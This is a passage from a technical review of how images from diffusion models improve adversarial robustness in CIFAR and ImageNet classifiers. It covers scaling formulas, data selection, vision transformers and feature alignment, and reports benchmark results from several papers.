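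Lowering β to gain clean accuracy also sacrificed less robust accuracy. With a million EDM images, lowering β from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 91.1% to 92.5% and lowered robust accuracy only from 63.4% to 62.3%. Raising β above 5 no longer increased robust accuracy.

The closest comparison between the two generators suggests that the newer one adds almost 2 points of robust accuracy. An earlier WRN-28-10, from *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), used a million DDPM images with the same batch size and number of epochs. It had 88.1% clean and 61.5% robust accuracy, compared with 91.1% and 63.4% for the EDM version. But its loss was somewhat different, and small changes to the training setup can matter. Wang and colleagues found that label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in each label, added 0.5 points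 by itself.

### The effect on robust overfitting

Without generated images, Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached its best robust accuracy after 91 of 400 epochs and then lost 9 points. By the end, its robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on the training images than on the test set. The table shows how this changed with the number of generated images. All the networks trained for 400 epochs with 512 images per batch.

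| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust at best epoch | Robust at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting shrank steadily as generated images were added and was gone at 500,000, so early stopping no longer made a difference. The gain from a million images is 18 points if models are compared at the end of training, but 9 points if they are compared at their best epochs. The 9-point figure is fairer because anyone can use early stopping.

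A likely reason is that the network can no longer memorise its training images. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training from Two Theoretical Views* (2023) illustrates memorisation with a small network trained on 20 artificial examples, each containing a true feature and random noise. The network learned part of the true feature and memorised the noise in each example. Its clean accuracy on new examples was 98.5%, but its robust accuracy on them was 17.5%, compared with 100% on the training examples. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images as they added generated images.

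Huang and colleagues found that training on generated images leads a network to represent images internally with fewer independent dimensions, in a way that generalises well. This fits the same explanation, since memorising individual images would require many dimensions.

In earlier experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues, adding a million images from DDPM prevented robust overfitting, but adding a million from BigGAN or VDVAE did not. A large number of images is therefore not enough if they are too similar to one another or too unlike real photographs.

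### Separating data from network size and training length

The 70.7% network of Wang and colleagues is larger and was trained for longer than the usual baseline, so we can't attribute the whole difference to generated images. Their other experiments change one factor at a time. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the best epoch of each run.

| Change | Held fixed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
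| No generated images to 1 million | WRN-28-10, 400 epochs, batch of 512 | 54.4% | 63.4% |
| 1 million to 50 million | WRN-28-10, 400 epochs, batch of 512 | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| 400 to 2,400 epochs | WRN-28-10, 20 million images, batch of 2,048 | 63.7% | 67.3% |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | 1 million images, 400 epochs, batch of 512 | 63.4% | 65.5% |

The first million generated images raised robust accuracy by 9 points, much more than any other change. Longer training had the second-largest effect, but it helps only with enough images, so part of its gain comes from the added data. Without generated images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%. With 20 million generated images, robust accuracy kept rising as training continued, although the last 800 epochs added only 0.2 points.

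Wang and colleagues attribute the small gain from 1 million to 50 million generated images to the network's limited capacity, but the short training schedule must also have contributed. A 400-epoch run with 30% real images uses only 14 million generated images in total, so most of the 50 million were never used.

With five million generated images, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 increased robust accuracy slightly, from 63.9% to 65.5%. A larger batch means fewer weight updates per epoch, so extra updates can't explain the gain. A batch of 512 reached 65.2% in this test, about a point higher than the same paper gives elsewhere for five million images and 400 epochs, so these runs probably lasted longer than 400 epochs. In 400-epoch runs with 20 million images, a batch of 2,048 gave lower accuracy than a batch of 512 (63.7% compared with 64.3%). Large batches may therefore help only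 in long runs.

At the speeds that Wang and colleagues report, training the WRN-28-10 for 2,400 epochs takes almost six days on four A100 GPUs, and training the WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs takes two weeks on eight. The team therefore repeated only one setting, the WRN-28-10 with a million images and 400 epochs. Five runs gave 91.12 ± 0.15% clean and 63.35 ± 0.12% robust accuracy. The team reports no spread for the headline results of 70.69% and 42.67%, which each come from a single setting.

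Gowal, Rebuffi and their colleagues measured the ten-run spreads only for networks trained without generated images. For other settings, they trained two networks and reported the one with the higher robust accuracy on 1,024 validation images. The main gains from generated images, between 6 and 9 points on CIFAR-10, are many times larger than any of these spreads. Differences of a few tenths of a point or less, such as 64.2% with 10 million images and 64.3% with 20 million, are too small to interpret from single runs.

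## Choosing how many generated images to use and of what quality

The best CIFAR-10 network of Wang and colleagues had 267 million parameters, and training it required processing 100 million images and computing an attack on each. A smaller network with more images, or the same network with better images, might have used that computation more effectively. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues ran a scaling study in which they trained more than 200 networks on CIFAR-10 images and fitted formulas that predict the loss from network size and the number and quality of the images.

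### The training runs

The team measured quality by FID, the distance between generated and real images in the feature space of a pretrained network. Five of their seven image sources were the same diffusion model, EDM, stopped after different numbers of sampling steps. The other two were PFGM++, which is closely related to diffusion models, and DG, which uses a second network to guide a diffusion model towards realistic images.

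| Generator | Sampling steps | FID | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 30 million |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 30 million |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 100 million |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 30 million |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 100 million |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 100 million |
| DG | 20 | 1.65 | 100 million |

They trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 and 316 million parameters, on sets of at least 5 million generated images and no real ones. With rare exceptions, each network trained on each image only once. A larger set therefore also meant a longer run, so the study can't separate the effect of more images from that of longer training. Wang and colleagues did separate the two, and found that training longer added more robustness than increasing the set beyond a million images.

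### The loss formula

The main formula predicts the TRADES loss on attacked test images. With the fitted constants filled in, it is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images.

- The first term is the loss caused by the limited size of the network. Ten times as many parameters reduce it by 42%.
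- The second is the loss caused by the limited number of images. Ten times as many images reduce it by 41%. The term is smaller when FID is high, so there is less to gain from adding more poor images.
- The last term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. It grows with FID, so no amount of data makes up for a poor generator.

A linear formula converts the loss to robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. For a network of 267 million parameters and 100 million images from DG, the three terms of the loss are 0.064, 0.109 and 0.561, which add up to 0.733 and give a robust accuracy of 70.8%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases. The constants are rounded, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the exact values.

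| FID | 267 million parameters, 10 million images | 267 million parameters, 100 million images | No limit on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.79 | 60.8% | 65.0% | 75.8% |
| 2.48 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 81.8% |
| 1.82 | 64.9% | 70.5% | 83.3% |
| 1.65 | 65.1% | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| 0 (perfect) | 66.8% | 74.3% | 89.8% |

Image quality matters more as the number of generated images grows. A perfect generator would add 1.7 points over DG with 10 million images and 3.5 points with 100 million. The best existing generators differ very little, and choosing DG over EDM with 20 steps should gain about 0.3 points.

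Stopping EDM after 10 sampling steps instead of 20 roughly halves the time to generate each image, but in the table it also lowers robust accuracy by about a point at 100 million images. According to the formula, recovering that point would take about 200 million images. Generating them would use up the time saved, and training on them would take twice as long, so 20 steps are the better choice for long training runs.

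Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the network and data terms to 40 runs on DG images, then fitted the two FID exponents to runs on images from EDM with 7, 10 and 20 steps. The formula also predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit, EDM with 6 steps and PFGM++. It failed for EDM with 5 steps, so they fitted a second formula to all seven generators. Its data term is

(7,000 / D + (0.007 × FID)^2.7)^0.22.

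Once the FID part is larger than 7,000/D, adding images helps little. The two parts are equal at very roughly 300,000 images for an FID of 35.54, 30 million for 6.79 and a billion for 1.65. Current image sets from the best generators are far below these limits, so more images would still help, but a few million images from the worst generator are already far more than is useful.

### Splitting a fixed budget

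The computation for a training run is close to

operations = 7,822 · N · D.

The constant is large partly because of the attack. Each training iteration takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, or calculations of the network's output. A ten-step attack accounts for 21 of these, the loss for 2 and the weight update for 4. The constant is also large because a convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so each forward pass takes about 290 operations per parameter.

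For Wang and colleagues' network, the formula gives 7,822 × 267 million × 100 million, or about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations. With the same compute budget, a network of 79 million parameters can process about 340 million images. The network term rises from 0.064 to 0.085, but the data term falls from 0.109 to 0.082. This slightly lowers the total loss, for a predicted gain of 0.4 points.

The measured gain was larger. Under AutoAttack, the network that Wang and colleagues trained has 70.69% robust accuracy, while a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on this budget reached 71.59%. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 93.25% and 93.11%. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the computation to classify an image, which matters more than the training budget for anyone who classifies many images.

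Both figures seem to come from single runs. In five runs of a smaller network, Wang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.9. But the two recipes also differ in the shape of the network, the generators and the learning rate, so the new split may not explain the whole difference. Better evidence comes from the other networks that the team trained on about the same budget, whose robust accuracy fell as their size increased. The result also tested the formula outside the range used to fit it. The team had excluded networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because the smallest ones did worse than predicted. The 79-million-parameter network falls in that excluded range and still did well.

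For good images, the formula implies that the network and the dataset should grow at nearly the same rate. With ten times the computation, the best network is about 3.0 times as large and trains on 3.3 times as many images. For the worst generator, a simpler fit to the lowest losses gives a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images for the same increase in computation. The network does not have to be exactly the best size, since one half as large can reach the same loss with about 10% more computation.

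### Mixing real and generated images

For their strongest networks, Bartoldson and colleagues added one real image for every seven generated ones, to raise the average quality of the training data. The largest of these networks, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters, reached the record robust accuracy of 73.71%. Training it took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, nearly seven times the budget in the example above, and its robust accuracy was 2.1 points higher than that of the 79-million-parameter network.

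At this ratio, about 62 million of the 500 million images that the record network processed were real, so it processed each CIFAR-10 training image about 1,250 times and each generated image about 1.5 times.

The classifier does not have to train on real images, however. Another network trained only on 300 million generated images, each seen once, and reached 71.7% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy, which was also better than the previous record. This result still depended on real data, because the generators had learned from the real images. The benefit of the 1:7 ratio is unknown, since the team doesn't report two runs that differ only in the mix of real and generated images. In earlier experiments by Gowal and colleagues, with a million DDPM images and a smaller network, the best mixture gave 2.3 points more than generated images alone.

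### The predicted limit

With perfect images, an infinitely large network and unlimited computation, the main formula levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, close to the team's estimate of human accuracy on the same attacked images. The team calculates that, even with perfect images, reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their record network used.

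The 90% figure is a long extrapolation. The record network's accuracy corresponds to a loss of about 0.69, while the limit corresponds to 0.48, and the relationship between loss and accuracy may not stay linear that far. The second formula puts the limit at a loss of 0.52, or about 87%. With images from DG instead of perfect ones, the main formula gives 84%. All of these limits assume WideResNets and the current training method. The formulas are more useful for choosing the next training run than for predicting the highest accuracy that can be reached.

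### Is quality the main cause?

The EDM runs are the best evidence that quality matters, because they used the same generator and changed only the number of sampling steps. As the steps increased, the lowest loss at each level of computation fell. Siedel and colleagues also say that the gap in quality and appearance between generated and real images limits the value of generated training data.

Huang and colleagues doubt that quality is the most important factor. They cite an earlier finding that images from diffusion models are easier to classify than real ones, which might explain why networks trained on them need fewer internal dimensions to separate the classes. On this view, generated images help because they show each class more clearly, not just because they look real. Huang and colleagues offer this as an idea for future work and didn't run an experiment that varies realism and ease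 of classification separately.

In the generator comparison by Gowal and colleagues, StyleGAN2 images improved robustness less than DDPM images despite having a slightly better FID, which gives some reason to doubt that FID predicts gains in robustness. FID combines realism and variety in one number, so two generators can have similar scores for different reasons. It is more useful for choosing the settings of one generator than for choosing between generators.

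The size of the gains also suggests that image quality has limited importance beyond a certain level. Wang and colleagues gained 9 points from a million generated images, but only about 2 of those points came from replacing DDPM, an older generator, with EDM.

### Guiding the generator towards separable classes

If clearer classes help, a generator could exaggerate the differences between them. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022) studied this first in the two-class Gaussian model, where real examples are centred on μ and −μ. They centred the generated examples on cμ and −cμ, so the generated classes are further apart than the real ones when c is greater than 1. They proved that the number of generated examples sufficient for robust learning is proportional to 1/c.

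A simulation with 100 inputs shows the size of the effect. The classifier learned from either 10 or 100 generated examples. The table gives its robust accuracy on real examples, with the standard deviation over 50 repetitions.

| Training examples | 10 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 68.4 ± 3.6% | 82.4 ± 0.3% |
| Generated, c = 0.5 | 46.1 ± 6.9% | 78.5 ± 1.1% |
| Generated, c = 1 | 65.6 ± 4.9% | 82.4 ± 0.3% |
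| Generated, c = 1.5 | 76.0 ± 2.3% | 83.4 ± 0.1% |

Exaggerated examples were better than real ones, but the advantage shrank from almost 8 points to 1 point as the number of examples grew. Averaging many examples removes most of the noise, so a stronger signal in each one matters less.

For photographs, the team changed the sampling process, which doesn't require retraining the diffusion model. At every denoising step, they calculated a contrastive loss, which is low when an image's internal representation is close to that of a chosen partner and far from those of other images in the batch. They then added the gradient of this loss, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the diffusion model's estimate of the noise.

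The table shows the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, with standard deviations over three runs. DDIM is a faster way of sampling from DDPM.

| Sampler | Generated images | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 50,000 | 56.29 ± 0.15% | 56.60 ± 0.17% |
| DDIM | 200,000 | 57.83 ± 0.28% | 58.24 ± 0.20% |
| DDIM | 1 million | 59.85 ± 0.26% | 59.99 ± 0.23% |
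| DDPM | 50,000 | 56.30 ± 0.06% | 56.18 ± 0.10% |
| DDPM | 200,000 | 58.28 ± 0.09% | 58.62 ± 0.12% |
| DDPM | 1 million | 59.03 ± 0.16% | 59.74 ± 0.26% |

Ouyang and colleagues write that guidance improved robust accuracy for every amount of data, but with 50,000 DDPM images, robust accuracy was slightly lower with guidance than without it. Only the gains with 200,000 and 1 million DDPM images are clearly larger than the variation between runs. Clean accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.9 points, with no consistent direction. Guidance probably helps a little, but generating 200,000 unguided images instead of 50,000 added 1.5 to 2.0 points, several times as much as guidance added at either size.

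### Selecting from a generated set

Another option is to generate more images than necessary and keep the most useful ones. This requires a score for each image. Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, used dynamic uncertainty, which measures how much a network's confidence in the correct label fluctuates during training:

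1. Train a network and record the probability that it gives to each image's correct label after every epoch.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of these probabilities over a sliding window of ten epochs.
3. Average the results over all the windows, and keep the images with the highest averages.

With a window of three epochs, an image with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 would score 0, and one with 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 would score 0.2. The network has little left to learn from the first image. For adversarial training, the team recorded the probabilities for the attacked version of each image.

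They first removed some of the real CIFAR-10 images. Without any removal, their WRN-28-10 had 54.2% robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Images removed | Scores from adversarial training | Scores from ordinary training | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.6% | 50.2% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 44.9% |

Scores from adversarial training worked better in both cases. The two kinds of score led to the same decision for only about two thirds of the images, when chance would give half. Ouyang and colleagues saw a similar difference when they selected 50,000 images by the size of the loss gradient. Robust accuracy was 49.5% with the gradient of the ordinary loss and 55.2% with that of the adversarial loss. With a million images, the two methods were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. A selection method that works for ordinary training can therefore be a poor choice for adversarial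 training, at least for small sets.

When Nieth and colleagues removed half of the images, choosing them at random worked better than using either score. A likely reason is that the most uncertain images are a biased sample, and a network also needs some typical examples of each class.

Scoring a large generated set this way would require training on all of it first, which selecting a subset is meant to avoid. The team therefore calculated scores for 100,000 generated images and the original training images, and estimated the scores of 2 million others from their nearest neighbours in a feature space. They kept a million images and trained a WRN-28-10 on them.

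| Choice of 1 million images | Clean, ℓ∞ | Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust, ℓ2 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.86% | 63.13% | 80.79% |
| Highest scores overall | 91.22% | 62.29% | 80.89% |
| Highest scores within each class | 90.50% | 63.56% | 81.28% |

The best selection method beat random choice by 0.4 to 0.5 points of robust accuracy, but under the ℓ∞ norm it lost about as much clean accuracy. Choosing the highest-scoring images without balancing the classes lowered ℓ∞ robust accuracy by 0.8 points. The team does not report how much results varied across runs. If these runs vary as much as those of Wang and colleagues, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.17 points. The gain may therefore be real, but picking the better of two variants may have inflated it.

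Choosing images by their estimated scores worked worse than choosing them at random. When the team removed half of a separate set of 50,000 generated images, robust accuracy was 48.5% with fully calculated scores, 45.4% with random choice and 42.1% with estimated scores.

A more basic problem is that this kind of selection saves little. All 2 million images already exist, and the length of training is fixed, so training on all of them would take no more computation than training on half. Nieth and colleagues didn't report how the two compare. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, going from 1 million to 5 million images with the same training length added 0.7 points, more than selection did here.

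Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*. They report that scoring adds less than 6% to the computation, but their adversarial results are the 2024 figures. Their new experiments used ordinary training. They kept only 5% of a million generated CIFAR-100 images. Over three runs, clean accuracy (± standard error) was 67.4 ± 0.2% with random choice, 70.8 ± 0.2% with estimated scores and 72.5 ± 0.2% with fully calculated scores. Scoring and training took 168 minutes with estimated scores and 441 minutes with calculated ones. Selecting images by score clearly helps when a short training run can use only a small part of the available images.

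The more recent *Let Training Guide Selection* (Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues, 2026) scores each generated image while the classifier trains, by taking the dot product of the gradient on that image and the average gradient on recent real images. If the real gradient is (1, −2), a generated image with gradient (0.5, −1) scores 2.5, and training on it should also lower the loss on real images. An image with gradient (−1, 1) scores −3, and training on it should raise that loss. The method accepts a whole batch if its average score is typical of recent batches, and otherwise removes individual images with unusually high or low scores.

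On CIFAR-100, removing about a quarter of the generated images in this way raised clean accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points for three text-to-image generators, compared with using them all. Removing the same share at random changed clean accuracy by −0.1 to +0.3 points. These tests used ordinary training, so they provide no direct evidence about robust accuracy. The gain may also be smaller for a generator trained on CIFAR-100, which should produce fewer unsuitable images.

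### Duplicated images

A generated set may contain near-copies, and long training runs repeat images anyway. In *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers*, Aghabagherloo, Abadi and colleagues (2025) added copies of randomly chosen real images to CIFAR-10 to test the effect of repetition. With ordinary training, clean accuracy rose from 70.7% without copies to 74.1% at a duplication rate of 30% and 75.1% at 60%. With adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, clean accuracy fell from 41.2% to 27.4% and then 20.9%, and robust accuracy did not improve.

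The study concludes that duplicates harm adversarial training, but its baseline is too weak to support a general claim. At almost the same budget, the WRN-28-10 of Nieth and colleagues reached 88.9% clean accuracy without any generated images, more than twice the baseline's accuracy. Copying a random 30% of the images only gives those images somewhat more weight, which should barely affect a well-trained network, so the 14-point fall suggests a problem with the training setup. The study also doesn't report the spread across runs and didn't test generated images.

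Results from stronger networks suggest that repetition is mostly harmless. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record network on each real image more than a thousand times, and they found no notable difference between runs that occasionally repeated generated images and runs that didn't. Heavier repetition of generated images does waste some training. In the 400-epoch runs of Wang and colleagues, robust accuracy was 1.1 points lower when each of a million generated images was used about 14 times than when images were drawn from a set of 50 million and rarely repeated.

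## Applying generated images to other networks and larger pictures

Nearly all the gains from generated images described so far were measured on WideResNets classifying 32-by-32-pixel pictures. Tests on transformers and on ImageNet show how much generated images help with other networks and larger pictures.

### Vision transformers on CIFAR

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and compares every patch with every other one. A WideResNet, like other convolutional networks, combines neighbouring pixels first and then progressively larger areas. Transformers usually need more training images to do well, and for years all the robustness records on CIFAR were set with WideResNets.

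Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained transformers on the 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released. Their main network, ViT-B/2, splits each CIFAR image into 256 patches of 2 by 2 pixels. The recipe stays close to the one for WideResNets, with a few changes:

- They use TRADES with a ten-step attack, with β = 3 on CIFAR-10 and β = 5 on CIFAR-100.
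- Each batch has 1,024 images, four fifths of them generated.
- Label smoothing is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the WideResNets.
- The Lion optimiser replaces stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a peak learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.5.
- They average the weights but don't stop early, and they test the last version of the network.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Every network trained with 50 million generated images.

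| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
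| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 77.92% | 42.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 6,000 | 82.45% | 44.07% |

Part of the smaller transformer's lead on CIFAR-10 comes from its settings. With the WideResNet's β of 5 and label smoothing of 0.1, ViT-B/2 had 93.03% clean and 71.07% robust accuracy, close to the WideResNet's results. It still has less than a third of the WideResNet's parameters and needs 44% less computation per image. Lowering β from 5 to 2 raised ViT-B/2's clean accuracy from 93.4% to 95.2% without reducing its robust accuracy, whereas the same change reduced a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by about a point.

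The optimiser doesn't explain the result. Switching a WRN-28-10 to Lion changed its robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%. The transformer does depend on Lion, though, and reached only 75% clean accuracy with SGD.

The best ViT-L/2 results are higher than those of the RobustBench leaders on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network processed about 500 million images, roughly as many as the record WideResNet of Bartoldson and colleagues, but its images came from a smaller and slightly less realistic set. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, the 10,000 epochs took about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

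They also varied the share of generated images, training ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs each time and testing it with a 40-step PGD attack.

| Share of generated images | Clean | Robust, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Generated images raised robust accuracy by up to 17 points. The network trained only on real images did not use early stopping, so it probably suffered from robust overfitting, which inflates that gain, as it did in the WideResNet runs of Wang and colleagues. Wu and colleagues found that a 90% share of generated images worked best, compared with 80% for WideResNets, and take this as a sign that transformers need more data. This is weak evidence, because accuracy at the two shares differs by only about a quarter of a point here.

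### Four million generated images on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues tested generated images on ImageNet with ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer with 16-by-16-pixel patches. Both networks started from DINOv3 weights, pretrained on unlabeled images. They then trained all the weights for 100 epochs with TRADES at β = 10, using a three-step attack at 4/255. They generated 4 million 256-by-256-pixel images with LightningDiT, a diffusion model, and tested the classifiers at 224 by 224.

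The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs under AutoAttack. The networks never trained on the ℓ2 attack in the last column.

| Network | Generated images | Clean | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91 ± 0.48% | 49.40 ± 0.44% | 40.01 ± 0.81% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40 ± 0.09% | 54.34 ± 0.09% | 43.54 ± 0.18% |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 73.75 ± 0.23% | 51.62 ± 0.02% | 53.26 ± 0.23% |
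| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67 ± 0.05% | 54.88 ± 0.16% | 50.75 ± 1.03% |

Under the ℓ∞ attack, robust accuracy rose by 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 for ViT-B/16. These gains are smaller than the 9 points on CIFAR-10, but there were also fewer generated images relative to real ones: about three per ImageNet training image, compared with 20 per CIFAR-10 training image (one million in total).

A better training recipe can reach the same robustness without generated images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained a ConvNeXt-B for only 50 epochs and measured 75.62% clean and 54.34% robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues reached the same robust accuracy with 4 million generated images. Singh and colleagues started from a classifier trained on ImageNet in the standard way and augmented the images heavily, for example with CutMix and mixup. On the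 smaller ConvNeXt-T, heavy augmentation alone added 4.9 points. Generated images may therefore have supplied some of the variety that augmentation can provide, as they seemed to on CIFAR-10. It is unknown how much they would add to the stronger recipe.

The starting weights matter even more. With the same training method, a ViT-B/16 that started from random weights reached 48.1% robust accuracy, 6.8 points lower than the one that started from DINOv3 weights.

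In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe earlier gains from generated images on ImageNet as limited. They scaled up the generated set and the network and reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. If they used the standard budget of 4/255, that is about 12 points above the RobustBench leader. The training loss oscillated, which led to overfitting, and they had to adapt the training strategy to reduce it. More generated images therefore don't always prevent overfitting at this scale.

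### Robustness to attacks in another norm

Training on the 4 million pictures made ViT-B/16 more robust to the ℓ∞ attack but 2.5 points less robust to the ℓ2 attack. ConvNeXt-B became more robust to both attacks. The ViT-B/16 results varied much more between runs under the ℓ2 attack, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate its budget on part of the picture. A budget of 2 is enough to change about 4,000 of the picture's 150,528 values by 8 levels each, twice the change the networks were trained to withstand. Training on the ℓ∞ attack never includes such perturbations, so a gain under one norm is not guaranteed to carry over to the other.

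The problem also occurs without generated images. When Singh and colleagues added heavy augmentation to ConvNeXt-T, robust accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.5% under the ℓ∞ attack but fell from 42.4% to 38.1% under the ℓ2 attack. They then replaced the network's first layer, which cuts the image into separate 4-by-4-pixel patches, with two small convolutional layers. After this change, augmentation raised robust accuracy by about 5 points under both attacks. The effect on robustness under a norm not used in training can therefore depend on details of the network that barely affect its size.

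Even when robustness carries over to another type of attack, training directly on that attack works much better. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the WRN-70-16 trained on ℓ∞ attacks with 50 million generated images has 69.8% robust accuracy, while the version trained on ℓ2 attacks has 84.9%.

Larger amounts of real data have improved robustness under several norms at once. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a very large transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a web-scale image collection. The model beat the previous ImageNet robustness records by 11.4 points under the ℓ∞ norm and 14.2 points under the ℓ2 norm.

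### Aligning the classifier's features with the diffusion model's

A diffusion model that generates training images also computes internal features of any image it processes. Huang and colleagues used these features as a second training signal, in a method called diffusion representation alignment (DRA). For each training image:

1. Add a little noise to the clean image, pass it through the frozen diffusion model together with its label, and record the features from a middle layer.
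2. Perturb the clean image with the usual attack and record the classifier's own internal features for the perturbed version.
3. Convert the classifier's features with a small trainable network, so that they have the same number of dimensions as the diffusion model's.
4. Reward the classifier when the two sets of features point in the same direction.

The full loss is

adversarial training loss − λ · cos( g(h(x′)), d(x̃) ),

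where x′ is the attacked image, h gives the classifier's features, g is the small conversion network, x̃ is the noisy copy of the clean image, and d gives the diffusion model's features. The team set λ to 1.2. Suppose that d(x̃) is (4, 3) and the converted features of the attacked image are (3, 4). The cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, which lowers the loss by 1.15. If the attack moves the converted features to (3, −4), the cosine is 0 and the loss doesn't fall at all. The classifier therefore learns to keep an attacked image's features close to what the diffusion model computes for the original.

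This adds about 4% to training time on CIFAR and 13% on ImageNet. The finished classifier doesn't need the diffusion model, so classifying an image takes no extra computation. The table gives the ImageNet results with DRA.

| Network | Generated images | Clean | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 74.53 ± 0.10% | 51.77 ± 0.12% | 44.65 ± 0.76% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 76.30 ± 0.18% | 56.42 ± 0.23% | 47.64 ± 0.23% |
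| ViT-B/16 | None | 76.23 ± 0.04% | 52.95 ± 0.03% | 55.41 ± 0.05% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 76.86 ± 0.06% | 55.53 ± 0.22% | 55.81 ± 0.92% |

For the ViT-B/16 trained with generated images, DRA raised accuracy by only 0.7 points under the ℓ∞ attack but by 5.1 points under the ℓ2 attack, more than making up for the earlier loss. Clean accuracy rose by about 2 points or more in every case.

On CIFAR-10, DRA raised the clean accuracy of the ViT-B/2 trained with 50 million generated images from 94.35% to 95.13% and its robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. DRA helps most when data is scarce. It raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points for a WRN-34-10 trained without generated images, but by 0.7 points for a WRN-28-10 trained with one million and 0.6 points with 20 million. With one million images, doubling the training time nearly matched DRA's gain under the ℓ∞ attack, but robust accuracy under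 the ℓ2 attack was 66.7%, compared with 69.2% for DRA.

### Evidence that images and features act differently

A classifier seems to learn partly different things from generated images and diffusion features, since using both on ImageNet helped more than using either alone. For ConvNeXt-B, the ℓ∞ gains were 4.9 points from images, 2.4 from features and 7.0 from both, which is almost the sum. For ViT-B/16 they were 3.3, 1.3 and 3.9, so there was more overlap.

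Huang and colleagues also split the internal features of each of their CIFAR-10 networks into principal components and kept only the first few. They counted how many components the network needed to retain 99% of its clean accuracy, and how many gave the highest robust accuracy.

| Training | Components for 99% of clean accuracy | Components for highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 9 |
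| DRA | 42 | 22 |
| Generated images | 11 | 11 |
| Both | 15 | 23 |

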